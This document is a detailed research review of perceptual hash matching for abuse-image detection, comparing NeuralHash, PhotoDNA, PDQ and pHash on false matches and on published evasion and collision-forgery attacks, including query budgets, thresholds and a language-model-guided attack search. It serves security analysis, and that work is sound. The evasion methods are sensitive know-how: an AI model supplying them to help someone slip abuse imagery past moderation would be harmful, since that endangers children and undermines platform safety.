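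Unrelated portraits probably match because they share the kind of layout a perceptual hash measures, with a face in the middle, shoulders below and a plain background behind. Each of these similarities affects many bits of the hash at once.

The researchers checked their use of equivalent bits by keeping only 56 randomly chosen bits of each hash, which made collisions common enough to count properly. The totals closely matched the birthday formula. In an earlier preprint, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) had estimated NeuralHash's effective strength at 32 bits, a similar figure. Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results and told the authors it was investigating solutions. The collisions are therefore accepted as real, but how often they occur among ordinary photographs is still disputed.

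Neither NeuralHash nor PhotoDNA produced a collision on the pictures without people. This is limited evidence, because at the rate Roboflow found on ImageNet, 20 billion pairs would produce only 0.04 collisions on average. Finding none shows that NeuralHash has at least about 33 equivalent bits on such pictures, but it could have 40 or 90.

### PhotoDNA on the same portraits

PhotoDNA's hashes are twelve times as long as NeuralHash's, but two hashes can match without being identical. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured the Euclidean distance between hashes, each of which is a list of 144 numbers. They used thresholds of 150 and 175, the range that Steinebach (2024) had recommended as a good compromise in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*.

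| Matcher | Pictures | Chance matches | Equivalent bits | Near-identical pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, exact match | Portraits | 12 | 31 | 64.7% |
| NeuralHash, exact match | Heavily blurred portraits | 270 | 26 | 47.3% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | Portraits | 1 | 34 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | Portraits | 32 | 29 | 17.8% |

At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit hash distinguished these portraits about as well as an ideal 96-bit hash that tolerates 17 wrong bits. Tolerance explains part of this, and uneven output probably explains some of the rest. When Steinebach hashed 160,000 varied photographs, the 144 numbers in each hash averaged about 64 on a scale from 0 to 255. An even spread would average 127.5, but much of the range was nearly unused.

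The 34-bit estimate is based on a single collision, between two portraits at a distance of 144, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 32 and 40. The 32 collisions at a threshold of 175 are much firmer evidence, and they show that PhotoDNA at that threshold wrongly matches different portraits more often than NeuralHash does with exact matching. But PhotoDNA also misses far fewer near-identical pictures, so the comparison doesn't show that NeuralHash is the better tool.

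### Steinebach's more favourable tests

Steinebach, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, found no false matches below a threshold of 200. In one test of 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, a set researchers often use because it is difficult, 0.3% matched a different photograph at a threshold of 225. In a larger test, Steinebach compared 600 randomly chosen pictures with 160,000 everyday scenes. The closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph. The next closest pair, at a distance of 221, was two shots from the same series.

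Steinebach's samples were too small to reveal collisions as rare as the one Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found at 144, which they present as contradicting these results. The cheerleader test covered 2 million pairs. The larger test, with 160,000 pictures, covered only about 96 million pairs, whereas comparing all the pictures with one another would have meant 13 billion. At the collision rate found among the portraits for a threshold of 175, 96 million pairs would produce 0.16 collisions on average, so a test of that size would find none about 85% of the time.

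Steinebach recognised this limit, calling the experiments minimal compared with practical use. Steinebach also warned, in line with the other study, that a service that scans billions of pictures a day against a much longer list might need a threshold below 150.

### One in 50 billion what?

In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament and the Council that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to testimony that Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, gave to the United States Congress in 2019. The testimony doesn't explain where the figure came from. The same number appears in a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. It may have begun as a target that people repeated until they came to cite it as a measurement, though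 the public record doesn't settle this.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA falls short of the target by many orders of magnitude. Whether they are right depends on what the 50 billion figure refers to.

If the claimed rate refers to pairs of pictures, the result at a threshold of 150 is only weak evidence against the claim. One collision in about 20 billion pairs is two and a half times the claimed rate, but a matcher that met the claim exactly would still produce at least one collision in a sample of that size about a third of the time. At 175, the rate is about 80 times the claimed one, which chance can't explain. Microsoft hasn't disclosed its threshold, so nobody outside the company knows which result applies.

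If the figure counts pictures, the claim is much stronger, because a matcher compares each upload with every entry on the list. With a list of five million hashes, one false match per 50 billion uploads would require a rate of one in 250 quadrillion pairs. The single collision at 150 would put PhotoDNA's rate at about 13 million times that.

The 2008 requirement refers to misclassifying "an image", which favours the stricter reading, but that reading is much harder to test. A laboratory can test the looser reading in an afternoon or so, because about 316,000 pictures contain 50 billion pairs. To test the stricter one, it would have to run well over 50 billion harmless photographs against a full list. Apple's test of 100 million photographs was at least 500 times too small.

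Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also mix units when they compare the claim with false-positive rates ranging from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 10. These rates are the share of pictures that match some other picture in the same collection, so they grow as the collection grows. Many are extrapolations to as many as 100 million pictures, and the highest comes from NeuralHash on heavily blurred portraits, not from PhotoDNA. For PhotoDNA on the pictures they actually hashed, the share was 0.001% at a threshold of 150 and 0.03% at 175.

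Other impressive figures in this debate have the same problem, and they aren't interchangeable. Steinebach quotes an NCMEC study that put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate below 1 in a trillion, and suspects that the study combined testing with mathematical assumptions. Apple's "one in a trillion" was the chance of wrongly flagging an account in a given year, and an account was flagged only after about 30 matches.

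A platform compares each upload with a whole list of hashes, so the chance of a false match per upload is roughly the rate per pair multiplied by the length of the list. With five million listed hashes, the portrait results imply a false match for about one upload in 330 with NeuralHash, one in 4,000 with PhotoDNA at 150 and one in 120 at 175. These rates would be ruinous for a large service, but they assume that uploads and listed pictures resemble one another as much as celebrity portraits do. Apple's own test found a rate about 100,000 times lower than one in 330. The length of Apple's list is unknown but unlikely to explain such a gap, and the variety of ordinary photographs probably explains much of it.

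### What counted as a miss

The study's high miss rates also need careful interpretation. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found at least 4,629 pictures in CelebA that they judged identical or nearly identical to another, and they counted a miss whenever the hash failed to match such a pair. Some pairs are true copies, perhaps with a different colour filter. Others are separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose, which hash matching isn't meant to find, just as it isn't meant to match Ofcom's two photographs of one hamburger. The study doesn't give the proportions, so nobody can tell how much of PhotoDNA's 24.1% miss rate is real failure.

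Steinebach made copies by compressing or resizing the original files, so every one was a true copy. PhotoDNA recognised about 98.7% of them at a threshold of 150 and 99.6% at 175. Both sets of results can be correct because they measure different things. Steinebach's results are the better guide to how well a matcher finds ordinary copies of listed pictures.

Another cause of NeuralHash's 64.7% is that the study counted only exact matches, although Apple may have meant to allow near ones. When McKeown and Buchanan saved photographs at low quality, only 49% of the copies kept exactly the same NeuralHash, but on average the copies differed from their originals by less than one bit out of 96. Allowing a difference of a few bits would match most of the copies that exact matching missed.

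Accepting hashes that differ by a few bits would admit more false matches, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel didn't count how many. For an ideal hash, a tolerance of five bits reduces the number of images needed for a chance match by a factor of about 8,000. Near-matches between real pictures aren't hard to find. Roboflow's post mentions that Sarah Jamie Lewis, who raised the problem of burst photographs, had found different pictures whose NeuralHashes differed by only two or three bits.

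Neither team tested its matcher on abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold such material for help but had received no positive reply when they submitted their paper. They acknowledge that CelebA is narrow, because most of its pictures are frontal views of celebrities and more than 70% of the people in them are white. Real collections are probably more varied, which should make chance matches rarer.

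Chance matches may be more common among abuse images than among other pictures. Dalins and colleagues compared the average values of PDQ's bits on abuse images from police files with those on about 322,000 lawful pornographic pictures and about 596,000 general photographs. The bits were most biased on the abuse images. The team thought this was natural, since pictures of one genre tend to share a composition. They didn't count collisions, so the size of any effect on false matches is unknown.

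### How far an operator can loosen the threshold

These error rates limit how far an operator can raise the threshold to counter evasion, because a very loose threshold would match more innocent pictures than any team of reviewers could check.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, measured how steeply false matches rise with the threshold. They took 1.19 million ImageNet pictures without faces, put 100,000 of them on a mock list and checked 500,000 others against it. They then applied the resulting rates to the 4.5 billion pictures a day that WhatsApp's users shared in 2017. The percentages below follow from their estimates for PDQ.

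| PDQ threshold | Harmless pictures matched | False matches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 5 million |
| 70 | 0.2% | 7 million |
| 85 | 3% | 135 million |
| 90 | 36% | 1.6 billion |

The rate at a threshold of 30 is almost certainly too high. Jain and colleagues assumed that no two ImageNet pictures were alike, but Roboflow had to set aside 8,272 exact duplicates. If each matches one other image, duplicates alone would produce a rate of about 0.1%. Duplicates also seem to explain why three of the other four functions in the study gave nearly the same rate at their strictest settings, since the rate of chance matches would have varied from one function to another.

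Duplicates can't explain the steep rise in error rates above a threshold of 70. Distances between unrelated PDQ hashes cluster around 128, with a standard deviation of about 8. Only a few in a million unrelated pairs have a distance of 90 or less, but each upload is compared with 100,000 listed hashes. Judging by the rise between 85 and 90, a list of five million would reach the same error rates at thresholds about seven bits lower.

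On general photographs, then, PDQ's operators can raise the threshold well beyond the recommended 30, perhaps to about 60, before chance matches overwhelm them. Dalins and colleagues would have needed a threshold near 60 to recognise copies after one common kind of edit, even with several extra hashes stored for each picture. They expected that threshold to produce more false matches, and the stronger bias they saw in abuse images suggests that operators may not be able to raise it as far for those images.

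PhotoDNA has less room to raise its threshold without adding false matches, at least on faces. Raising it from 150 to 175 let PhotoDNA recognise 294 more of the near-identical portraits but added 31 false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel stopped their analysis at 225 because false matches increased so quickly above that. In Steinebach's tests, even a threshold of 300 would have let PhotoDNA recognise only 38% of the copies made with the ordinary edit it handled worst.

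An operator can use a higher matching threshold if it hires more reviewers to handle false matches or, as Apple planned, acts only after several matches. But an evader needs only to move a picture's hash just past the highest threshold the operator can manage. Keeping the threshold secret gives limited protection. Jain and colleagues found that distances between unrelated pictures were nearly the same in ImageNet and in a collection of dog photographs, so anyone with a local copy of the hash function can estimate that limit.

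## Attacks by someone who can run the hash function

Someone with a local copy of a hash function can alter a picture, hash it, measure how far the hash has moved and try again as often as they like. Because a perceptual hash changes gradually as the picture changes, they can tell from each trial whether the alteration helped. If the hash is 10 bits away from the original, an evader builds on an alteration that raises the distance to 12 and discards one that lowers it to 9. A forger instead keeps alterations that bring the hash closer to the target.

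Failed trials use only computing time, and nobody else sees them. When Jain and colleagues attacked hand-designed hashes, most pictures needed a few hundred rounds of search, each hashing hundreds of trial pictures, so one success took roughly a few hundred thousand hashes. A desktop computer can compute that many, but no one could upload a few hundred thousand variants of an abuse image to a live service without being noticed.

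In the eight-cell toy hash described earlier, an attacker who knows the design can calculate which bits flip easily. An attacker who can only run the program has to find them by experiment, and brightening one cell by a point will usually leave the hash unchanged. The listed image in the example has an average brightness of 120 and one cell at 118, and brightening that cell by three points flips its bit. The brightest cell, at 200, would have to darken by 92 points to flip its bit.

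An imitation of the hash function is less useful to an attacker than a copy. Prokos and colleagues trained one neural network to reproduce the outputs of PhotoDNA and another to reproduce those of PDQ. They crafted collisions against these imitations and tried them on the real functions. None of the 30 attempts on either function worked, and the team attributed this to the networks having learned the functions badly. A more accurate imitation might succeed, but the result suggests that keeping the program secret gave some protection while it stayed secret.

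### The attack as an optimisation problem

Jain and colleagues wrote evasion down as a problem in optimisation. Let x be the listed image, δ the change to its pixels, v a measure of how different two pictures look, and T the matching threshold. The evader's task is to

minimise v(x, x + δ)
subject to distance(H(x + δ), H(x)) > T

with every pixel still within the normal range of brightness. For a crafted collision, let s be a harmless starting picture and h a hash on the list. The forger's task is to

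minimise v(s, s + δ)
subject to distance(H(s + δ), h) ≤ T

The forger needs the listed hash but not the picture behind it, and neither attacker needs to know how H works.

A higher threshold T makes evasion harder and forgery easier, so researchers who assume a higher T than operators use will overstate how easy forgery is and understate how easy evasion is.

The evader's condition only requires the altered picture to be far from its own original, so by bad luck the picture might still be close to another entry on the list. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mock lists of up to 50,000 pictures.

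At the stricter of the two thresholds tested for each hash, the matcher flagged very few of the altered pictures, though it flagged more as the list grew.

For one function, Jain and colleagues could prove how small the change δ can be. They took pHash and removed its final rounding step, which leaves a purely linear calculation. If the shrunken picture changes by δ, the hash changes by Aδ, where the rows of the matrix A are perpendicular to one another and have length one. Multiplying by such a matrix never lengthens a vector:

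‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

The hash can never move farther than the picture does, so an evader who wants to move it by T must change the picture by at least T. The team also showed that a change of exactly T is enough if no pixel goes out of range. At the highest threshold they tested, this minimum is about 5% of the brightness range per pixel. Their general search, which did not use the function's design, needed between 5% and 7.7%. For this simplified function, knowing the design could therefore have reduced the change by about a third at most.

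### Evasion of hand-designed hashes

Jain and colleagues tested five hand-designed functions: PDQ, pHash with and without its rounding step, and two simpler ones. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures in each of ten runs, at four thresholds per function, and treated each function as a black box even where its design was public. Every attack succeeded except on a single picture, in one run against one of the simpler functions.

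PDQ needed the most visible changes. At a threshold of 90, the team could evade it for 73% of pictures while changing pixels by no more than 10% of the brightness range on average. They call changes of this size imperceptible, which is an overstatement, since 10% is about 25 steps on the usual scale of 255. But the content of the pictures remained easy to recognise, which is enough for someone trying to evade detection.

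This is one of the best-supported results in the field. It is based on 10,000 pictures, and for PDQ it covers thresholds from the recommended 30 up to 90. The same team estimated that a matcher set to 90 would flag 36% of harmless uploads, so no operator could use a higher threshold in practice. The study did not cover crafted collisions or PhotoDNA.

### Both attacks on NeuralHash

After the first NeuralHash collision in August 2021, Struppek and colleagues measured how often such attacks work. They extracted the network from a Mac, which gave them its full design and a working copy, and attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the secret list.

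The attack produced an exact crafted collision for 90.8% of the pictures. The forgeries averaged 0.965 on structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical pictures. Many looked almost untouched, but others had conspicuous patches of colour. The team measured effort in search steps rather than hours, and a forgery took 1,190 steps on average.

The researchers made forgery easier by aiming each picture at whichever of the 20,580 hashes was already closest. Judging by the spread of distances between unrelated NeuralHashes, the closest would typically have been about 25 bits away, compared with 48 for a hash picked at random. An attacker with only one or two listed hashes would have to change many more bits of the picture's hash.

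Evasion was far easier. The attack flipped at least one bit of the hash for every picture, which is enough to defeat exact matching. It took about five steps, and the altered pictures had an average similarity of 0.9999 to the originals. Accepting near matches would not have helped Apple much. When the team required more than half of the 96 bits to flip, the attack still worked on every picture, with an average similarity of 0.96.

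### PhotoDNA leaks

Such experiments were not possible on PhotoDNA for its first decade because NCMEC, to which Microsoft gave the rights, kept the program secret. By 2021, a copy that someone had extracted from forensic software was circulating online. That September, Neal Krawetz published what he believed to be a description of the algorithm, but Prokos and colleagues attacked the leaked program as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs.

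They chose 30 random pairs of ImageNet pictures and tried to give one picture in each pair a hash close to the other's. Microsoft keeps its PhotoDNA threshold secret, so they estimated one by hashing 157 unrelated photographs. The closest two PhotoDNA hashes were 1,809 apart, so they set the threshold at 1,800. The same procedure gave them 90 for PDQ.

All 30 attempts against PDQ succeeded. The success rate against PhotoDNA is unclear, because the team reports 17 successes out of 30 in one place and 25 to 27, depending on the version of the attack, in another, and doesn't reconcile the figures. Each PhotoDNA attempt took about four hours on a six-core desktop computer with a gaming graphics card. The reported time for PDQ is about three hours on a much larger machine, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the total for all 30 attempts, or six minutes each.

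PhotoDNA forgeries also looked better than PDQ forgeries, which became very noisy as they approached their targets. In one example, the team brought a PhotoDNA hash to within 342 of its target with only slight damage to the picture.

Prokos and colleagues also showed that PhotoDNA can be evaded in less than an hour, even by someone who learns only whether each image they try matches. They illustrated this with a photograph of a boat but gave no success rate.

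### From hours to minutes

Zhang and colleagues applied one method to pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, testing evasion on 50 pictures and crafted collisions on 50 pairs. Every evasion attempt succeeded. Every crafted collision also succeeded against the three hand-designed functions, pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA. Against NeuralHash, the collision success rate was 92% or 98%, depending on how the team measured visible damage.

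To compare their method with the earlier one, they repeated the PhotoDNA attack at a threshold of 1,800. The attack always succeeded and took half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor, without a graphics card, but it changed the pictures more than twice as much as the attack by Prokos and colleagues. There is a trade-off between speed and appearance. When Zhang and colleagues let their PDQ attack run for about 45 minutes instead of four, a standard measure of perceived difference fell by about a third.

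Deryck and colleagues described PhotoDNA mathematically in March 2026. They found that the function is piecewise linear, meaning that within certain limits its output changes in proportion to its input. It is also differentiable, so an attacker can calculate which changes to a picture will alter its hash most efficiently. Earlier teams had to estimate this by trial.

With that description, the team produced exact collisions, in which a forged picture has the same hash as its target. They also evaded the function with pictures they describe as perceptually identical to the originals. They tested the attacks on both PhotoDNA itself and their reconstruction. Success rates were at or close to 100%, and the attacks took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop.

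| | Prokos and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Deryck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| What the attacker had | Leaked program | Leaked program | Mathematical description |
| Hardware | Desktop with graphics card | Desktop without graphics card | Laptop |
| Time per PhotoDNA forgery | About 4 hours | About 30 minutes | Seconds or minutes |
| Closeness to the target hash | Near match | Near match | Exact match possible |
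| Success rate | 57% to 90% | 100% | Close to or equal to 100% |

### Why the cost fell

The time needed for a PhotoDNA forgery fell by a factor of between 24 and 1,440 in three years, if "seconds or minutes" means anything from ten seconds to ten minutes. The hardware became more modest over that period, so faster computers can't explain the drop. Three other things changed.

The leak first made the attacks possible, and better search methods then made them more effective. Prokos and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence of this, because they tried several methods on the same 30 pairs with the same leaked program and threshold. One method succeeded 3% of the time, another 63% and their own 90%. The improvement from four hours to half an hour is harder to interpret, because four hours was the time the team allowed for a full run, not the time a picture needed to reach the threshold. In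 the example that ended at a distance of 342, the distance had already fallen below 1,800 after 8,200 of 20,000 rounds, or about an hour and 40 minutes. Zhang and colleagues stopped as soon as a picture matched, and they accepted more damage to the picture. Their method is probably faster, but not eight times faster.

Designing a better search still takes expertise, but the amount needed may fall too. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guide the development of attack programs.

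The mathematical description accounts for the last and largest step, but Deryck and colleagues also used different search techniques, so the two effects can't be fully separated. The description clearly made exact collisions practical, which neither earlier team had achieved with PhotoDNA. It also removed most of the trial and error. NeuralHash never went through these stages because anyone who extracted the network had its full design at once.

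PhotoDNA itself stayed the same throughout, so each improvement in the attacks applied to the same target as the last.

### Microsoft's response

The researchers reported their findings to Microsoft in October 2025. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, a set of lecture slides (Preneel, 2026), quotes the company's reply that the behaviour "does not constitute a security vulnerability" and did not call for immediate intervention. Microsoft said that perceptual hashes were never meant to provide cryptographic guarantees and that experts already knew people could manipulate them. According to the trade publication CyberInsider, Microsoft also confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

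Microsoft is right about the design goals. Facebook likewise warned in its specification of PDQ that the function was not built to resist adversaries. But in its reply Microsoft considers only whether the weakness was already known, and the new finding was how easy it is to exploit. An operator might reasonably tolerate a forgery that takes an expert four hours and often fails, but want to reconsider once a laptop can produce one in a minute.

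### Would the forgeries match in practice?

Most of the earlier forgeries look less threatening given the thresholds they used. For PDQ, Prokos and colleagues aimed for a distance of 90 and Zhang and colleagues for 92, about three times the recommended threshold. Both figures come from the closest pair among 157 photographs. This is a reasonable way to avoid false matches in a collection that small, but the resulting threshold is far too loose for a list of many thousands or millions. A PDQ forgery at a distance of 90 would therefore fail to match on any service that kept its false alarms under control.

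Prokos and colleagues could bring every PDQ forgery to an exact match if they let the attack run long enough, but the resulting images had heavy visual noise. In the example they show, the picture was already badly degraded at a distance of 38.

The PhotoDNA thresholds have a similar problem, which a difference in units hides. Prokos and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues add up the differences between the 144 numbers in two hashes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and they worked with thresholds of 150 and 175. The two measures obey a simple inequality:

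Euclidean distance ≥ (sum of differences) / √144 = (sum of differences) / 12

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 3,855, and their forgeries ended at an average of about 3,851. This means a Euclidean distance of at least 321, so these forgeries would not match at Euclidean thresholds of 150 or 175. A forgery that only just passes a threshold of 1,800 has a Euclidean distance of at least 150, and probably nearer 190 if the differences follow a bell curve, so it would probably fail too. The best forgery by Prokos and colleagues, at 342, would have a Euclidean distance of about 36 on the same assumption and would easily match.

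Zhang and colleagues' figure of 3,855 is more than twice the 1,809 that Prokos and colleagues found, although Zhang's team used a leaked PhotoDNA program with the same 157 photographs and the same distance measure. Neither team explains the difference. Their results for PDQ were identical, so they probably ran PhotoDNA differently.

Deryck and colleagues produced exact collisions for PhotoDNA, and Struppek and colleagues produced them for NeuralHash. Because the hashes in an exact collision are identical, the colliding images match at any threshold.

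For evasion, however, the loose thresholds make the results more convincing, because a picture's hash has to be further from the original's to avoid a match. Zhang and colleagues changed all 50 of their pictures so that the PhotoDNA hashes were more than 3,855 away from those of the originals, a Euclidean distance of over 321. Even the threshold of 300 that Steinebach tried, at which false matches would be a serious problem, would miss them.

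### Other limits of the experiments

Some of the samples are small. If an attack works on 27 of 30 pictures, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. If it works on 50 of 50, the true rate could still be as low as 93%. Small differences between methods are therefore meaningless, but this matters little for the overall conclusion, since an attacker whose first picture fails can try another.

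The measures of image damage are also imperfect. Jain, Struppek, Prokos, Zhang and their colleagues used formulas that compare pixels or image features, along with examples for readers to judge. Such formulas can't be used to tell whether someone scrolling through a chat would notice a forged picture or think it worth saving. Evaders can damage an image more than forgers can, because people who want the content will tolerate some noise.

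By contrast, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*, found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash resilient to attackers who don't know the design, under realistic limits on distortion and the number of queries. An attacker with a local copy can make unlimited queries but still has to limit the distortion.

The researchers ran all these experiments on their own computers, with harmless pictures. Zhang and colleagues argue that harmless pictures are a fair substitute because the hash function processes them in the same way. That is true of the calculation, but abuse images may differ in composition. No team tried its pictures on a live service, which might resize or recompress an upload before hashing it. Those changes could push a forgery that barely matches back over the threshold, so that it no longer matches. The researchers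 also didn't test the forgeries on human reviewers.

### A forger needs a listed hash

Even an exact crafted collision is useless unless its target is on the list. The researchers chose their own targets in the experiments, but a real forger has to get one from a list that curators keep secret. Microsoft's terms for its online PhotoDNA service restrict access even to scan results.

An outsider who computed a hash from an abuse image would be committing a serious crime by possessing the image, and could not easily confirm that it was listed. Insiders could obtain a listed hash more easily. Prokos and colleagues point out that American prosecutors charged former Twitter employees in 2019 over alleged spying on critics of the Saudi government. Someone in a similar position at a company that scans images might be able to obtain a listed hash and also learn who triggers a match. If a system stored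 the list unencrypted on every phone, anyone could obtain a listed hash.

Nor does secrecy stop the censor described earlier, whose target is a public picture that anyone with a local copy can hash.

In their 2026 work on PhotoDNA, Deryck and colleagues also recovered the rough shapes in a picture from its hash alone, which gives an idea of how much a leaked hash could reveal. In April 2026 Microsoft's website still stated that a PhotoDNA hash is not reversible and cannot be used to recreate an image. Rough shapes show much less than the original photograph, so the second claim may be true if read narrowly.

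## Attacks by someone with limited access

Most of the successful attacks described so far needed hundreds of thousands of trial hashes or more, which is practical only with a local copy of the function. Without a local copy, an attacker's success depends on what they can still learn from each attempt.

An attacker who can see the hash of each picture they submit, or its distance from another hash, can tell whether an alteration helped, even if they get only a limited number of tries. Someone who uploads pictures to a live service learns at most whether the service blocked or accepted each one. Suppose the service uses PDQ with a threshold of 30. If an evader's alterations move the hash by 10 bits and then by 25, the service blocks both pictures, and the evader can't tell that the second was closer to escaping. A forger is worse off because their harmless picture starts about 128 bits from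 the target, and the service accepts every version until the distance falls to 30. The forger learns nothing until the forgery has worked. An attacker with no feedback can only prepare a picture on some other hash function and hope it also works on the one under attack.

Researchers call most of these attackers "black-box", which can be misleading. In laboratory studies, the term usually describes someone who doesn't know the design but does see hashes or distances. For example, the black-box attacker in *Double Down on Defense* (2026) receives a distance score for every query, which a person uploading pictures to a live service doesn't get.

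### Rationing the hash function

Jain and colleagues concluded from their attacks that perceptual hashes are not robust to black-box evasion. Jordan Madden and colleagues at Binghamton University disagreed, arguing in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that earlier teams had let attackers make too many queries and damage the picture too much.

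The experiments tested attacks on PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash with 100 ImageNet pictures, six versions of the attack and at most 5,000 queries per picture. The attacker could see hashes and could change a picture by at most about 10% of the brightness range on average. A forgery succeeded if its hash differed from the target's in at most 10% of the bits, and an evasion succeeded if its hash differed from the original's in at least 30%.

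No forgery succeeded against any of the three functions. None would have succeeded at a limit of 30% either, so the result doesn't depend on a strict definition of success. With 100 pictures, the true success rate could still be 3% or 4%.

Evasion went very differently. The table gives the success rate of the best attack at three distances.

| Hash | At least 10% of bits changed | At least 20% | At least 30% |
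|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| NeuralHash | 99% | 77% | 28% |
| PDQ | 64% | 10% | 1% |

Madden and colleagues describe all three functions as notably robust. But PhotoDNA is clearly not robust against evasion, and in an appendix they limit their claim about evasion to PDQ and NeuralHash.

Even there, the claim depends on the 30% requirement. The team chose it because most pairs of different pictures are at least that far apart, but an evader only has to move a picture past the operator's threshold. For PDQ, 30% means 77 bits, but at the recommended threshold an evader needs to change only 31, or 12%, and the table suggests that roughly half of the pictures would get through. If an operator set the threshold near 77, a few per cent of harmless uploads would produce false matches, judging by the earlier estimates for a list of five million. NeuralHash with exact matching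 offers almost no resistance, since changing one bit is enough to evade it and the attack changed at least ten in 99 pictures out of 100.

The PhotoDNA figures are harder to apply to a real matcher. The team counted differing bits, but PhotoDNA matchers compare the values of the 144 numbers in each hash, and flipping one bit can change a number by as little as 1 or as much as 128. A hash with 30% of its bits changed may therefore be far from the original or fairly close to it.

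### Why other teams succeeded

Much of the disagreement arises because some attacks used more queries. Madden and colleagues list the number of queries used for some of the earlier results, by Jain and colleagues on evasion and by Prokos and colleagues on forgery.

| Attack | Success with 5,000 queries | Success with a larger budget | Larger budget | Image damage with the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
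| PDQ evasion | 1% | 73% | Up to 8 million | 10% |
| PDQ forgery | 0% | 100% | 600,000 | 42% |
| PhotoDNA forgery | 0% | 83% | 2 million | 19% |

PDQ evasion gives the clearest comparison because both teams allowed the same damage to the image, and Jain and colleagues even required a larger change in the hash. They used a different search method, but the obvious reason for their success is that they allowed up to 1,600 times as many queries. The forgery results are less clear because the successful forgers also did two to four times as much damage as Madden and colleagues permitted. Nobody has tested whether the same method could produce a PhotoDNA forgery within the 10% limit using 2 million queries.

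Madden and colleagues attribute the resistance partly to noise. A perceptual hash changes gradually over large alterations, but a very small alteration may flip no bits or an unpredictable few, so a handful of trials is a poor guide to which changes help the attacker. If that is right, the protection should weaken as the attacker gets more trials, because the random errors average out.

The limit of 5,000 queries doesn't represent any particular attacker. Someone with a local copy can run millions of queries, while someone uploading abuse images to a live service could make far fewer than 5,000. The team chose the limit partly because its copies of the hash programs ran slowly on ordinary processors, which restricted how many pictures and queries it could handle.

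### Getting more from each query

A query limit also protects less as attackers learn to use fewer queries. In July 2026, Krylov and colleagues reported on a system that uses a language model to help rewrite attack programs over many generations and keeps the versions that score best. The task was forgery against pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, using 30 pairs of ImageNet pictures.

The system judged each program by a composite score, in which lower is better. The score combines the share of forgeries that came close enough to the target hash, the number of queries they took and the damage to the picture. Compared with the best of the starting programs after the team had tuned them, the best evolved programs lowered the score by 41.2% on NeuralHash, 38.3% on PDQ, 34.0% on pHash and only 8.1% on PhotoDNA.

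An improvement in any of the score's three parts would lower it, so a 41% lower score doesn't mean 41% fewer queries or 41% more successes. The team says its programs succeeded at least as often as existing black-box attacks, with substantially fewer queries and less damage. Its claim that the results reveal weaknesses in widely deployed moderation systems is too strong, because the attacks ran against the hash functions alone and relied on seeing the hash after every query.

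The small gain on PhotoDNA might mean that the function is harder to attack efficiently, or that the starting programs were already good. Either way, the mathematical description by Deryck and colleagues now offers a faster way to attack PhotoDNA. Automated search is more useful against a function whose design is still secret, if the attacker can obtain its hashes.

### Carrying an attack over from another hash

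Some evasion requires no queries. Madden and colleagues also applied four ordinary edits to 1,000 pictures without any search. One of those edits changed at least 30% of the hash bits for every picture under PhotoDNA and PDQ, and for 96% of pictures under NeuralHash. An evader who tries this on a live service is still guessing, because the operator may have listed hashes of edited copies too.

A more careful attacker can prepare a picture using a hash function they do have. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *It's Not What It Looks Like* by altering pictures to evade pHash and then checking them against four other hand-designed functions, with thresholds set to keep false matches low. Their basic attack hid every picture from pHash, but only 32% to 66% from the other functions. A variant designed to work against other functions hid 72% to 84% from them, but changed the pictures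 more visibly.

Evasion carries over from one function to another because they all measure the broad layout of light and dark, so a change that disturbs one tends to disturb the rest. Forgery is much less likely to carry over, because the forger must come close to one particular hash, and each function gives the same image a different hash. This may be partly why the forgeries that Prokos and colleagues made on imitation networks failed.

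The variant designed to work on unknown matchers succeeded about 77% of the time on average. That rate would be excellent for someone hiding one picture that is checked only once, but it is poor for someone with a collection. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting ten pictures past an unknown matcher is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%.

### Tests on live search engines

Hao and colleagues then tested altered pictures on four reverse image search engines, which find web pages containing copies of a picture. They chose 50 photographs of faces that were already widespread on the web, altered them on their own computers using pHash, and submitted them. The table shows how often a true copy appeared among the first ten results.

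| Search engine | Original picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 96% | 36% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% |

The team reports complete success on both TinEye and Bing. The TinEye result is impressive, but the Bing result is less so because Bing had found only 17 of the 50 original pictures before the attack. Yandex could still find two-thirds of the pictures it had found before the attack.

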